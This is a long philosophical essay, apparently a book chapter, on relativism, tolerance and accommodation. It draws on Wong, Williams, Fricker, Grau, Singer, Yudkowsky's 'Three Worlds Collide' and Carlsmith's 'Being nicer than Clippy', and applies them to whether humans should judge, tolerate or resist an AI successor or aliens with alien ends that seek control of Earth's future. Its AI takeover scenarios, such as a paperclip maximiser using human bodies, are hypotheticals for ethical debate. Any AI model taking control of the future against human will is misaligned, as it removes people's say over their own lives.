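Wong's justification principle is in some tension with his relativism. Kant thought that we owe respect to all rational beings, whatever society they come from, because reason requires it. A relativist who rejects this claim about reason has to find another basis for the principle.

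Wong thinks there are several reasons to accept the principle. Utilitarians who follow John Stuart Mill could accept it because they believe people can't be happy unless they run their own lives. The philosopher Alan Gewirth defended a right not to be drawn into dealings with others without one's informed and uncoerced consent, and Wong thinks this right would also support tolerance. Others may accept the principle out of sympathy, or because they want to live in a community whose members respect each other.

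Gewirth is not much help with the tension, since he also thought that his principle bound every rational agent. Mill's argument supports the justification principle only where leaving people alone makes them happier. The desire to live among people who respect each other is a better basis for a relativist, who has no reason to doubt that people have this desire, though someone who lacks it isn't being irrational.

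Wong acknowledges that some moralities don't contain the principle. He agrees with Williams that relativists can't coherently claim that everybody has a reason to be tolerant. He claims only that people with certain moralities, such as liberal ones, have such a reason. These people should apply the principle even to societies that reject it. So we might have a duty not to interfere with the censors even though they would have no such duty toward us.

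Wong's story about the opium trade illustrates the danger, though he uses it to make a different point. In an interview with Marshall, in *the pluralist*, he explains that the Chinese government outlawed opium trafficking in the nineteenth century, but British and other traders bribed local officials to keep it going. The imperial commissioner at Canton tried to stop them. To justify this to the Western nations, he studied a textbook of international law with a missionary's help. He was looking for reasons that the people he was interfering with already accepted, much as the justification principle recommends, but Britain still went to war with China.

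### Pluralistic relativism

In *Natural Moralities* (2006), Wong defends the more ambitious view that every adequate morality must include a commitment to living peacefully with people who have other values.

Wong can argue this because he does not think every morality is adequate. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023), he defines relativism as the view that no single morality is true or most justified, which leaves open how many are. His own view, which he calls pluralistic relativism, is that more than one morality is true or most justified, but not all are.

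Wong arrives at this view by asking what morality is for. He told Marshall that it helps people cooperate without relying on force and helps each person put conflicting motives in order. Reviewing the 2006 book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Christopher Gowans describes these two functions as promoting social cooperation and individual flourishing. Wong compares moralities to bridges. People build many kinds of bridge, but nobody can design a good one on a whim, because it has to carry people across and the available materials have particular strengths and weaknesses. The materials of a morality are human beings, who have both selfish and unselfish motives.

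Several requirements follow from this, according to Wong:

- *Reciprocity.* An adequate morality tells people to return good for good, because few of them would go on cooperating if they never got anything back.
- *Justifiability to the governed.* It must not subordinate anyone's interests on the basis of falsehoods, such as the natural inferiority of a race or the natural incapacity of women.
- *Room for personal relationships.* Children need close relationships to become adults who can set priorities and act on them, so an adequate morality can't demand complete impartiality.
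- *Accommodation.* It values constructive relationships with people with whom one seriously disagrees.

These requirements rule out some moralities but leave a lot open. Wong thinks adequate moralities often share values but rank them differently. He grew up in a Chinese American family in the Midwest, where his friends' family duties seemed lighter than his own, and his mother told him she didn't understand the American obsession with happiness. He also describes a scene from the film *A Great Wall* (1986), in which a girl in China learns about privacy from her American cousin and objects to her mother opening her mail. The mother doesn't see why she needs permission to know what is going on in her daughter's life. The two can disagree about this while both accepting that family and independence matter.

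Wong thinks there is a case for restricting speech in Western societies too, when it seriously threatens the trust people need to live together. Speech that stirs up hatred can also frighten its targets into silence, which defeats some of the purpose of free speech. Many European countries have made Holocaust denial illegal. So a society that restricts its press for the good of the community may be giving priority to something we also value. But if it did so to protect the lie that a minority is naturally inferior, it would violate Wong's second requirement.

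Gowans doubts that these differences in priorities show relativism is true. A universalist, who believes in a single true morality, could say that one general principle permits different rankings in different circumstances, just as one rule about driving covers both Jack and Mary. Wong replies that the requirements still let groups choose some of their priorities, and that these choices help determine which moral statements are true for them.

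Gowans then asks about people who dissent from their group. A few Confucian families in the United States might rank family above independence when most of their neighbours do the opposite. If the American ranking determines what is true for Americans, these families seem to be mistaken just because they are in the minority. Wong could answer that they also belong to the Confucian tradition, but then they belong to two groups whose rankings conflict. In his interview with Marshall, Wong denies that people are subject to a morality because they belong to a group. He thinks each person combines influences from several traditions in their own way. On this view the dissenters need not be mistaken, but morality comes close to being relative to individuals, which Gowans thought Wong wanted to avoid.

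### Accommodation in practice

Wong's argument for accommodation starts from the fact that people who need to cooperate often disagree about morality, even when they share the same values. Cooperation could not last if it always depended on agreement. Since morality exists partly to promote cooperation, an adequate morality has to help people keep working together while they disagree.

Accommodation requires more of people than tolerance does, since you can tolerate neighbours by never speaking to them. Wong wants people to learn from those they disagree with, compromise with them when possible, and settle disputes in ways that preserve the relationship. He accepts that this cannot always be done.

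Female genital cutting is one of the two main cases in Wong's 2023 book. Earp explains in *Between Moral Relativism and Moral Hypocrisy* that people sometimes use it as a counterexample to relativism because they think it is so harmful and sexist that it must be wrong in every culture. Others accuse these critics of cultural bias and double standards.

Pluralistic relativism does not imply that genital cutting is acceptable wherever it is customary. If a society's only defence of cutting was that women are naturally unable to control themselves, it would be relying on the kind of falsehood Wong rules out. Serious damage to women's health would also count against the practice, since morality is supposed to help people flourish. But outsiders need to know what the practice does and why people value it to apply these tests.

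Wong thinks outsiders are poorly placed to judge this quickly. People tend to favour their own group and to exaggerate how alike the members of other groups are. He adds that many of his readers live in societies that profited from exploiting other peoples and excused it by calling those peoples' moralities savage. He therefore recommends a serious effort to find out how other people justify what they do. He thinks moral questions are often too urgent to suspend judgment in the meantime, but that being less confident in a moral belief may properly affect how one acts on it.

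Wong cites Fuambai Ahmadu, an anthropologist with family in Sierra Leone, who chose to undergo excision as an adult and disputes the claim that it destroys women's sexual pleasure. He also cites the historian Lynn Thomas, who studied a 1956 ban on clitoridectomy in Meru, Kenya. The ban failed to protect adolescent girls who defied it by cutting themselves and each other. They became known as *Ngaitana*, meaning "I will circumcise myself".

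A compromise proposed in Seattle in 1996, which also appears among Wong's sources, shows what accommodation might involve. Somali mothers had asked Harborview hospital to circumcise their daughters. The doctors considered making a small cut in the hood of the clitoris, removing no tissue, in the hope that the families would not have something much worse done elsewhere. The hospital abandoned the idea after public protests. The proposal would have kept the families in touch with the doctors and probably reduced the harm, but it would still have meant cutting girls for no medical reason.

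The parents and the doctors might both accept such a compromise, but the girl is the one being cut. The justification principle applies to the cutting too, because it interferes with her. Someone who accepts the principle has to ask whether the girl would accept the cut if she were rational and informed, and nobody can be sure what a small child would come to value. The principle therefore protects an adult like Ahmadu, who chose excision, much better than it protects parents who choose it for a young daughter.

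For abortion, the other main case, Wong draws on work about Ireland's Citizens' Assembly. Ninety-nine members of the public, chosen to represent the population, heard from experts and campaigners on both sides and discussed the country's constitutional near-ban on abortion. In 2017 they recommended a much more liberal law, and about two thirds of voters approved removing the ban in a referendum the next year. The assembly offered a way to reach a decision after people had listened to those they disagreed with, but it did not find a compromise, since opponents of abortion lost.

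Accommodation can also happen between two people. Wong cites research by Sarah Cowan and colleagues, who found that many Americans morally opposed to abortion would still help a friend or relative having one. They call this discordant benevolence. If Alice drove Claudia home from the clinic, she would be doing more than tolerance requires, without changing her mind about abortion.

None of this obliges people to tolerate everything. Wong wants them to balance their willingness to learn from others against the importance of standing up for what they think is right. He describes students who put a noose and a Confederate battle flag on the statue of James Meredith, the first black student at the University of Mississippi, and thinks it is clear that the law should punish such acts. The victims' need for protection from intimidation outweighed the students' need for a constructive relationship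 with them.

### Does accommodation depend on relativism?

Accommodation holds in every adequate morality, so it does not depend on whether a society accepts Kant's idea of respect. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Wong no longer argues from relativism to tolerance. He derives accommodation from the universal part of his theory, which sets out what every adequate morality must be like, and not from the claim that there is more than one adequate morality.

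This objection seems correct. Suppose there is a single true morality but people will never agree on what it is. They would still need to cooperate, and cooperation would still break down if it depended on agreement. A universalist could therefore accept Wong's whole case for accommodation.

鍾 suggests a different way to connect relativism and accommodation. Pluralistic relativism says both that there is no single true morality and that adequate moralities must meet certain requirements. Accommodation is one of those requirements, so it is already part of the theory and Wong doesn't need to derive it from the claim that there is no single true morality. This describes Wong's view accurately, but Herskovits also made tolerance part of his relativism. Wong does much better than Herskovits because he argues for including accommodation. But his argument is about cooperation, so someone could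 accept that there are many true moralities and reject accommodation, or the reverse.

Relativism may still affect the attitude with which people accommodate each other. A universalist can regard compromise as a concession to people who are wrong. Wong thinks we sometimes see that people who disagree with us are being reasonable, which shakes our confidence that only we are right. He calls this experience moral ambivalence and thinks relativism explains it best. Gowans suspects that few people feel it unless they already accept something like Wong's theory. If he is right, moral ambivalence is poor evidence for relativism, but relativists might still be more willing than universalists to learn from their opponents.

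Another objection is to Wong's view of human nature. He requires reciprocity because he thinks people are persistently self-interested. Gowans points out that Mahayana Buddhists believe everyone can overcome self-interest completely and become a Bodhisattva, who seeks enlightenment for the sake of all beings. If they are right, Wong has mistaken a common human limitation for a permanent one. Even if he is right about humans, a being that had never been self-interested might need a very different morality.

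### Who can claim tolerance or accommodation?

The two versions of Wong's argument require different things of the people we are supposed to leave alone. The justification principle requires only that they can respond to reasons. Harman's visitors from outer space meet this condition, since they are rational and know exactly what they are doing. We could not justify fighting them by appealing to anything they care about, so the principle, taken literally, gives us a reason not to resist them. It is only a prima facie reason, though, and is easily outweighed in a framework that values human survival.

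Accommodation requires more of the other side. Wong defends it as something people need to keep cooperating when their moralities conflict, so it presupposes that the others have a morality that serves cooperation and are willing to cooperate with us. The censors, the Somali mothers and Claudia could all meet these conditions, and an AI successor might or might not. Harman's visitors, who want nothing from us, do not meet them.

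## The samurai and the alien rulers: Williams on distance and taking sides

Wong's accommodation is meant for people who have to deal with one another. Bernard Williams refuted vulgar relativism in 1972, but he went on to defend a relativism about people with whom we have no dealings, which he called the relativism of distance. According to *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020), a lecture on his philosophy, he first argued for it in 1974 and never changed his mind. On this view, some outlooks are so remote from ours that it is inappropriate to call them right or wrong. An AI civilisation could be very remote from ours, so a relativist might hope to use this view to show that humans should not condemn one.

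### Real and notional confrontations

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams observes that relativists try to explain conflicts away. For example, the Greek thinker Protagoras held that if a wind feels cold to one person and warm to another, it is cold for the first and warm for the second, and there is no further question about the wind in itself.

Williams thinks this kind of relativism can't work for ethics. If the members of a society have always used words like "right" and "wrong" without thinking about any other way of life, they can't discover when they first meet strangers that "right" had meant "right for us" all along. It is too early for relativism before the meeting, because they have no idea of an alternative to "us", and too late afterwards, because they have to see beyond their existing rules to decide how to respond.

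But Williams also thinks that people who understand how ethical outlooks vary, and why, need a better response than insisting that they are right and everyone else is wrong. He rejects the single line that both relativists and their opponents draw between one group and all the others. Other groups are at varying distances from us, and it matters above all whether a question has to be resolved about which life people are going to live. He therefore distinguishes two kinds of confrontation:

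- Two outlooks are in *real confrontation* at a particular time if both of them are real options for some group of people.
- They are in *notional confrontation* when people know about both, but one or both are not real options.

An outlook is a real option for a group if the group already has it or could go over to it. People can go over to an outlook only if they could live inside it in their actual historical circumstances without losing their hold on reality or extensively deceiving themselves. The life of a medieval samurai is not a real option for us. Enthusiasts could buy armour and swear loyalty to a lord, but they would still be citizens of a modern state pretending to be samurai. Options can also be asymmetrical. Williams says that members of surviving traditional societies can go over to some version of modern technological life, but we can't go over to theirs.

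According to the relativism of distance, words like "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" apply to an outlook only when our confrontation with it is real rather than notional. Williams doesn't think this holds for every subject. Nobody today could go back to believing in phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, but we can still say the theory is false.

People who make no judgment about the samurai have nothing to tolerate, so even where the relativism of distance applies, it doesn't recommend tolerance.

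### Testing a sword on a passer-by

In *Styles of Moral Relativism*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses a story about samurai who tested their swords before battle by trying to slice through a random passer-by with one blow. Like Mary Midgley and Michele Moody-Adams, she doubts that medieval Japan as a whole approved of the custom. The passer-by surely didn't, and neither did anyone who cared about him or ran the same risk. Someone who says the custom was right for medieval Japan may just be siding with the samurai against their victims.

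Williams's relativism requires only that we refrain from appraising whole outlooks. He doesn't say that the custom was right for the samurai. He also suggests that justice may be an exception. Our conceptions of justice descend from those of past societies, and we can ask whether a society was just without asking whether anyone was to blame. We also no longer believe the religious and metaphysical stories that hierarchical societies used to justify themselves, so we can ask whether people accepted those stories only because of the power the stories were supposed to justify. We might therefore still be able to call the samurai's society unjust, even if we have to stop calling his outlook bad.

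Fricker (2010), in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*, thinks this exception leads to many more, because many of our other moral concepts have ancestors too. If having an ancestor allows us to call a feudal society unjust, it should also allow us to call it cruel. She suspects that Williams was really objecting to people who blame the dead, and she proposes giving up only the blame. Her example is a schoolmaster who caned boys a few decades ago, when nearly everyone considered it proper discipline. She thinks we can say that what he did was bad without blaming him, because his time and culture had not put him in a position to see it as we do.

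Fricker's proposal is more attractive than Williams's because it lets us say what was wrong with killing the passer-by. If we extended it to beings whose history had left them unable to see why human lives matter, we could judge their attack on us terrible without blaming them for it. Harman reaches a similar verdict on his visitors, but Fricker rejects his reason for it. She thinks it absurd to hold that we can't morally judge Hitler because he didn't share our motives.

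### Beings whose outlook we could never adopt

Suppose aliens land on Earth who live to make pentagons, and they want the ground our cities stand on. Humans couldn't come to live for pentagons without deceiving themselves, so by Williams's definition of a real option the confrontation looks notional, and we should make no judgment. But we and the aliens would have to settle which way of life would continue here, and Williams said this mattered above all.

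Fricker finds the same problem between human societies. Williams claims that all confrontations between cultures today must be real, so relativism no longer applies across merely spatial distance. She replies that a group of Western liberals could not authentically take on the moral outlook of a Yemeni village, so by his own definition the confrontation is notional. The definition would also put the Victorians beyond criticism, which Williams did not intend, because hardly anyone today could internalise their reasons for denying women the vote. More fundamentally, Fricker asks why our ability to convert to an outlook should affect whether we may appraise it.

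Williams can avoid some of this. His definition of a real confrontation requires only that *some* group could live in either way. If the villagers could adopt a version of modern life, the confrontation is real, even if the liberals could never adopt the villagers' way of life. A successor that could come to share human values would be like the villagers. But the definition does not help when neither we nor the successors could adopt the other's outlook.

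Gray (2024), in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, argues that Williams can meet Fricker's criticisms under a new interpretation of what he meant by "outlooks". It matters how finely we divide outlooks. Nobody can return to the Victorian outlook if it includes being ashamed of bare ankles, but we have hardly left it if it is the general outlook of an industrial society with a parliament. No plausible division would make the pentagon-makers' outlook that close to ours.

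Carol Rovane reads Williams differently. In a passage that Fricker quotes, Rovane takes a notional confrontation to be one with an outlook so far beyond our reach that we couldn't tell whether it conflicted with our own. This would make notional confrontations very rare. Fricker objects that Williams was asking a practical question about how people could live, and his examples support her. Rovane's reading would not remove the puzzle either, because we might be unable to make sense of a successor's values and still see that it was destroying our homes.

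The best solution is in a footnote to Heysse's *Bernard Williams on the History of Ethical Views and Practices* (2010). Heysse thinks that "going over to" an outlook poorly explains the difference between real and notional confrontations. Our confrontation with a present-day outlook is real even if we can't imagine adopting it, because we and its supporters have to live on the same shrinking planet. This departs from Williams's definition but fits his purpose. It also partly answers Fricker's question, since people who have to decide what to do about each other need to appraise each other, whether or not either side could convert.

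If Heysse is right, any beings who came to Earth and wanted to control its future would be in a real confrontation with us, however strange they were, and the relativism of distance would give us no reason not to judge them by our own standards. The samurai is different because nobody alive has to decide whether to fight him.

### Sealing values into the future

At the end of the same chapter, Williams says he thinks later generations are a unique case, because our confrontation with them can be purely notional while we still have some responsibility for their values. We can try to fix those values in advance, or refuse to try.

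Williams argues that to be confident in making sure future generations shared our values, we would need to be both confident in those values and convinced that they were objective. He thinks the confidence is good but the conviction is misguided. Without that conviction, he says, we have reason to stand back from affecting the future, just as we have reason to stand back from judging the past. He concludes that "we should not try to seal determinate values into future society".

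Williams thinks we should try to leave later generations the resources for an adequate life and what we take to be our knowledge, together with the practices of free inquiry and reflection they need to use it. He admits that this favours some forms of life over others. He thinks we have reason to pass on more to our immediate successors, "our children at least", because people who have values want to reproduce them. But if new developments gave us more influence over the outlooks of distant generations, he thinks we would do better not to use it, except to pass on free inquiry and reflection.

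Williams advises against sealing determinate values into the future. Giving control of the future to an AI successor with fixed ends would do that, though the values would not be human ones. His advice is therefore not a reason to let AI successors pursue whatever ends they like.

The argument also has a gap. Williams says earlier in the chapter that a lack of objectivity does not imply any relativistic attitude. A woman could believe that her hatred of torture has no objective basis and still want to make sure that nobody is ever tortured again. Williams needs a further premise to get from her belief to a reason for standing back. He could reply that he is describing an attitude that suits reflective people like his readers, who already value free inquiry. That is consistent with the rest of his view, but it gives no reason for restraint to people who don't share the attitude.

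### No cosmic point of view

In *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006, Williams considers aliens who arrive and mean well. He spends most of the essay preparing for this case by asking whether humans need a special justification for caring more about humans than about other creatures.

People used to think that the universe, or God, took a particular interest in us. Some Renaissance writers celebrated human beings as the most perfect in creation. Martin Luther thought them wretchedly fallen, but he still believed that their fall was of absolute importance. Others are so impressed by the size of the universe that they conclude human life hardly matters. Williams thinks this last group makes a version of the same mistake, because they imagine a cosmic scale on which we get a very low score. He thinks there is no such scale. His argument then goes roughly as follows:

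1. There is no cosmic point of view from which anything is important or unimportant.
2. So when we give humans special consideration, we need not be claiming that they are more important than other creatures, period. We may mean only that they are more important to us.
3. Critics of this preference can't appeal to a cosmic point of view either.
4. So we have to decide whether "it's a human being" is a good reason from within human ethical life, where people already treat it as one.

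When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they try to rescue them without first asking how intelligent they are. Some philosophers would rather base such decisions on properties like rationality or self-awareness. Williams asks why those properties matter. If they matter because we value them, then being human matters too, because we also value that. If they matter because the universe is better for containing them, the argument again relies on cosmic importance. Grau (2016), whose *A Sensible Speciesism?* is the best defence of Williams's essay, concludes that these philosophers are in the same position as the people they criticise.

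That seems right, but the argument shows only that a preference for humans is no worse grounded than a preference for rational beings, which leaves people free to hold either.

### The comparison with racism

A racist might also say "He's one of us," so the philosopher Peter Singer and others regard the preference for humans as a prejudice, which they call speciesism. Williams points to two differences between this preference and racism.

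The first is that racists and sexists have seldom treated race or sex as a sufficient reason. When they have had to justify themselves, they have claimed that black people or women were less intelligent or less moral, and these claims were false and helped keep an unjust system going. People who say "it's a human being" don't usually rely on any further claim. Williams admits that this doesn't prove they aren't prejudiced, since a critic could say it only shows how deep the prejudice goes.

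The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that this difference is an accident. A racist could treat race as a basic reason, and someone who favours humans could invent an excuse, such as the claim that only humans have souls. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, not how they must work. This is fair to Williams, but the difficulty remains, because a racist who stopped making excuses and professed loyalty to white people would be no better than before.

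The second difference is more convincing. Other animals can't ask us for a justification or understand one, so the only question about our relations with them is how we should treat them. A white man who thinks the only question about women or black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because they can answer him.

This difference disappears when intelligent aliens land, which is a problem for the resisters. Williams himself says that anyone who thought the only question was how we should treat the aliens would have seriously underestimated the problem. The aliens could ask why they should count for less than humans, and "because you aren't human" would be a poor answer if we were proposing to enslave them.

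The answer is better if the aliens are proposing to govern us. Williams notices that people with critical views mostly oppose group loyalty in dominant groups and favour it, up to a point, in subordinate ones, though he doesn't try to explain why. One plausible explanation is that dominant groups use loyalty to control others, while subordinate groups use it to avoid being controlled. Humans with alien rulers would be the subordinate group. Their loyalty would be more like that of the Basques, Williams's example of a group that wants to preserve its identity within a larger society, than like white supremacy.

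### Collaborators and resisters

Some alien arrivals would be ethically easy to deal with. If they wanted to eat us, Williams thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights. He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that against an attacking tiger he would defend "not my right, but myself". If they offered help that we could recognise as help, we could accept it.

In the hard case in *The Human Prejudice*, the aliens are benevolent, reasonable and fairly good-looking. They are far more successful than we are at running peaceful societies, and they have found that too much cultural autonomy or self-assertion by a species is destructive. So they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and as many of our cultural peculiarities as necessary.

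Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would organise under a banner like "Defend humanity", and he insists that this is an ethical appeal. It expresses loyalty to one's species, which he thinks also moves people to rescue strangers from a burning building. We rarely have to state this loyalty, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in the same way.

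The collaborators would need arguments they could share with the aliens. Some philosophers believe that the correct moral principles are the ones that all rational agents could accept. Even these principles might not favour the collaborators, because the principles might not settle how two very different species should live together. The best solution could be for the two species to sign a non-aggression pact and live apart. But if they did have to live together, shared principles might not even require the aliens to tolerate human peculiarities. The aliens would know from long experience that tolerating them leads to instability and injustice, and the collaborators would have to agree.

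Now suppose that the aliens, after a fair and well-informed study of our history, decide that we can't be reformed and that this part of the universe will never improve until somebody removes us. Williams says that if the collaborators were reluctant to accept this, they couldn't be sure that their reluctance wasn't, by their own standards, just another self-serving prejudice, though he doesn't say they would have to accept it. He thinks the only question left is then "Which side are you on?"

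The Martians in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, a different group of aliens, suggest a way to judge the milder proposal. They threaten to destroy the planet unless humans agree on a particular form of ethical life, and within a couple of generations humans do. To preserve the agreement, the Martians would have to keep people terrified, destroy their power of reflection or give them a powerful myth. Williams concedes that if the system ran well without any of these, the Martians must have given humans a satisfactory way of life. It would be satisfactory because people could live in it stably and reflectively.

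The benevolent managers make no threats, but they plan to remove some of the attitudes that might lead people to object. If people later said they were happy with the change, this would therefore be weak evidence that the managers were right. It would be stronger evidence if people could still question what the managers had done.

### "The side that does what is right"

Singer answered Williams's question in 2009, in a passage that Grau quotes. He thinks we should reject the tribal instinct to support our own side whatever it does, and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could see no alternative to removing our species. But he would accept our removal if it were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery.

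This is a good answer to the question as Williams puts it. People also ask "Which side are you on?" of citizens who won't support their country in an unjust war, and it is a weak argument there. Singer doesn't need a cosmic point of view either. Someone who cares about the suffering of all creatures could side with the aliens out of compassion, and Williams himself calls it a human disposition to extend our sympathies to other animals. But humans could accept Singer's principle without accepting the aliens' verdict, because they would have to trust the aliens that nothing less than our removal would be enough, and they could reasonably refuse.

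Williams tries to discredit impartial compassion by asking what it would be like to have it completely. Utilitarians sometimes appeal to an ideal observer who knows about all suffering and cares about it equally. In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams argues that taking on all that suffering would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet. Singer counts both suffering and happiness, and he and Savulescu reply that the argument works only against people who want to minimise suffering and don't count happiness.

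Grau thinks they miss the point, because an observer who felt all the world's pain would be too tormented for the world's pleasures to be much consolation. He compares this to a scene in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which Alyosha says he would not create a world of happy people if it required torturing one child to death. Grau may well be right that nobody could take on all suffering and stay sane, but an impartial judge can weigh an injury without feeling it, just as a doctor can decide which patient to treat first without being in pain.

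Grau has a better reply to another of Savulescu's objections. Savulescu says that species membership is just a matter of chromosomes or the ability to interbreed, and that these can't be morally important. He suggests that we wouldn't much mind finding out that half of the population is based on silicon instead of carbon. Grau agrees, but he thinks people who value humanity have in mind an everyday idea of a human being, not the biologist's, and that our silicon neighbours would fit it. So being made of silicon would not by itself put an AI outside the group humans are loyal to. A successor with alien ends that had never shared our way of life would be much harder to include.

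Savulescu concedes that on his own view we might have reason to save or create vastly superior beings "rather than continue the human line". He thinks people could still resist out of self-interest, even against their moral duty. Grau points out that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether someone with purely universal principles could justify resistance *morally*.

Grau claims only that being human can be one legitimate moral consideration among others, and he leaves open when it counts and for how much. He even allows that a non-human could sometimes have a higher moral status than a human. He also argues that this position doesn't depend on Williams's scepticism about objective values. If people have reasons that don't depend on what they care about, one of these might be a reason for humans to care about humanity, so an objectivist could also side with those who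 resist the alien rulers.

Williams's argument permits humans to resist the alien rulers out of loyalty to their own kind, without first proving that the universe is better off with humans in charge, but it does not show that they must resist. Williams accepts that people can argue about the merits of group loyalty, and that such loyalty often comes with coercion, lies and violence. Since there is no cosmic point of view, collaborators who care more about peace than about human independence aren't making a mistake about the universe either. Similarly, a Basque who speaks only Spanish to her children may disappoint her neighbours, but she hasn't overlooked a fact that obliges her to speak Basque.

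## Aliens who eat their children: restraint as one's own value

Williams's benevolent aliens want to reform us. Eliezer Yudkowsky's science fiction novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) also has aliens like this, but adds a species that humans want to reform, so the same people have to decide both whether to interfere and whether to resist. Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, wrote it partly to illustrate points about metaethics. Its main character learned as a child that neither God nor any basic moral fact could override his own scruples, so he can't settle either question by consulting a neutral standard.

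### What each species proposes

In *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the first part of Yudkowsky's story, a human starship meets crystalline aliens whom the crew call Babyeaters. Their ancestors kept their young in tribal pens and couldn't grow enough food for all of them. Tribes raised more survivors if they ate most of the young early, and they treated parents who spared their own as traitors. The rest of Babyeater morality grew out of this rule, and their word for "good" literally means "to eat children". A parent may have a hundred children, of whom one survives. The children can think and talk, and they run away and protest. Their parents love them and regard overcoming that love as a holy sacrifice. Technology would have allowed the Babyeaters to have only one child each, but they chose to keep eating their young.

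The Babyeaters' ends are alien in the strict sense. They send the crew a long, carefully composed argument that humans should eat their children too, because this would speed up human evolution. But they have never tried having thousands of children instead of hundreds, which would speed up their own. They were eating children millions of years before they knew what evolution was, so refuting the argument wouldn't stop them.

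The ship's pilot wants to destroy the alien vessel, raise an army and rescue the children. The engineer then reports that a swallowed child's brain survives for about a month, probably in great pain. But the rescued children would grow up wanting to eat their own. Humans could exterminate the species or imprison it forever. They could also alter its genes so that its members had one child at a time, but the crew's expert on aliens thinks the altered adults would loathe themselves. The commander, Akon, refuses to attack, because the Babyeaters could have fired first and didn't.

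Then a more powerful species arrives. The Superhappies have abolished suffering among themselves, and they feel other creatures' pain as their own. They propose that all three species change:

- *Babyeaters* would eat their children only before the children became conscious.
- *Humans* would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. They would also have extra infants and eat them before they became conscious.
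- *Superhappies* would eat infants on the same terms, acquire a sense of humour, make art that humans like and learn to enjoy more complex pleasures.

The Superhappies mean the eating of infants to compensate the Babyeaters, and the humour and art to compensate humans. They expect to have to force the Babyeaters to comply, and the crew doubt that humans are any freer to refuse. Akon admits that the offer is more generous than anything humans had planned for the Babyeaters, whom nobody had thought of compensating.

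Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, Akon accepts and the Superhappies transform humanity, though many people kill themselves first. In the other, a crew member knocks Akon out with a stun gun and takes command. The crew then blow up the star of a human colony of fifteen billion people, most of whom have no time to escape. This cuts the Superhappies off from the rest of humanity, but they can still reach the Babyeater children.

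### Where the crew's reasons come from

When one of the crew starts to say that you can't impose human standards on the Babyeaters, a colleague slaps him. His objection relies on tolerance, a human standard that the Babyeaters don't share. They use the same symbol for "wrong" and "mercy", and they punish anyone who fails to punish. In some of their science fiction, the heroes have to exterminate monsters who don't eat their children. So a human who adopted Babyeater standards, including eating children, in order to be tolerant would become less tolerant.

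He then suggests that the children may want to be eaten. They don't, and they have not yet acquired the adults' moral instincts. Like the passer-by on whom the samurai tested his sword, they belong to the society but don't share the values used to justify killing them. If the crew respected Babyeater values, they would be favouring the parents over the children, and they would need a reason for that.

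The crew's reasons for restraint are all human ones. They feel bound to an opponent who has held fire, they dread bringing war back after centuries of peace, and they find it horrible to wipe out a species that has honour and literature. Their reason for interfering, sympathy with the children, is human as well. What the Babyeaters want still matters as one consideration in a human decision, because humans care about what an intervention would do to them.

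Humans also disagree about how much weight to give such considerations. When Yudkowsky published *Three Worlds Decide*, the fifth part of the story, some readers were willing to accept the Superhappies' terms, while others wanted to blow up a star immediately. One reader asked why we should care about crystalline beasts, since nobody wants to turn lions into vegetarians. So "human values" is shorthand for a set of frameworks that overlap a good deal.

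The novelist Peter Watts remarks in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* that the crew find it surprisingly hard to explain why baby-eating is wrong. It is hard if the explanation has to persuade a Babyeater, but for most humans it is enough that the children are in agony and want to live.

A character who advises Akon tells him that the Babyeaters aren't asking the same question as humans, whatever word the translator uses for their "should". This differs slightly from relativism. A relativist would say that both species make incomplete judgments and complete them with different frameworks, whereas the adviser thinks the two words mean different things. But on either view, people who deny that there is a neutral standard can still value others' freedom, just as they can value kindness. Their other values, such as concern for victims, limit how far this one extends. Relativism gives people no reason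 to start or stop valuing others' freedom.

### The people who like paperclips

*Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, defends a commitment of this kind. Clippy is a hypothetical AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and would use human bodies as raw material. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI sometimes picture humans as differing from Clippy only in wanting to fill the galaxies with something more enjoyable than paperclips. A simple utilitarian who wanted to maximise pleasure might have the same reasons as Clippy to use our bodies as raw material. But most human ethics is also about how to treat those who want different things.

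Part of this ethics is niceness, Carlsmith's term for giving other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. If aliens don't want to die, that is a reason not to kill them, though other reasons can outweigh it. He doesn't conclude that we should try to satisfy everybody's preferences equally, partly because some people are sadists. But he thinks we should be the kind of beings that aliens would not fear if they learned they were about to create us.

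Carlsmith's main thought experiment concerns a sect of humans who like paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they fill their garages and backyards with boxes of paperclips. He thinks a liberal should treat this as the sect's own business, like collecting stamps or listening to noise music. He then supposes that the sect prospers by honest means until it is more powerful than all other groups combined. Everyone else keeps their rights and a very large backyard, but most of the future's resources go into paperclips.

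Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste. But he thinks it is very different from murder or theft, and that competing with the sect for distant galaxies would be more like racing another country to settle empty land than repelling an invasion. People may do things in self-defence that they may not do to a competitor. He adds that if we let more differences in values justify violence, we will get either more violence or a world where everybody has the same values.

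The argument relies on Carlsmith's stipulation that the sect will never abuse its power. Nobody could be that sure about real strangers, and people who feared a later attack would have a reason to limit the sect's power earlier. Liberal societies also tax honestly earned fortunes and break up monopolies, so they could limit the sect's share without treating its members as invaders. Carlsmith asks whether we might tax rich paperclip-lovers for the benefit of poor staple-lovers, but leaves the question open.

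Carlsmith is more convincing when he distinguishes strange ends from harmful ones. Liberals sometimes cross a boundary to stop a worse violation behind it, such as a parent torturing a child at home. He points out that Yudkowsky's aliens eat conscious, suffering children, and that a species that merely spent its resources on paperclips would not have given the crew the same reason to intervene. He thinks a human who woke up among peaceful paperclip-makers who did not suffer should mostly leave them alone.

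Under the Superhappies' amendment, the Babyeaters would eat only infants that had never been conscious, so their custom would still be strange but no longer harmful. Carlsmith's distinction would then give humans a strong reason to tolerate the custom, however revolting they found it, but no reason to join in.

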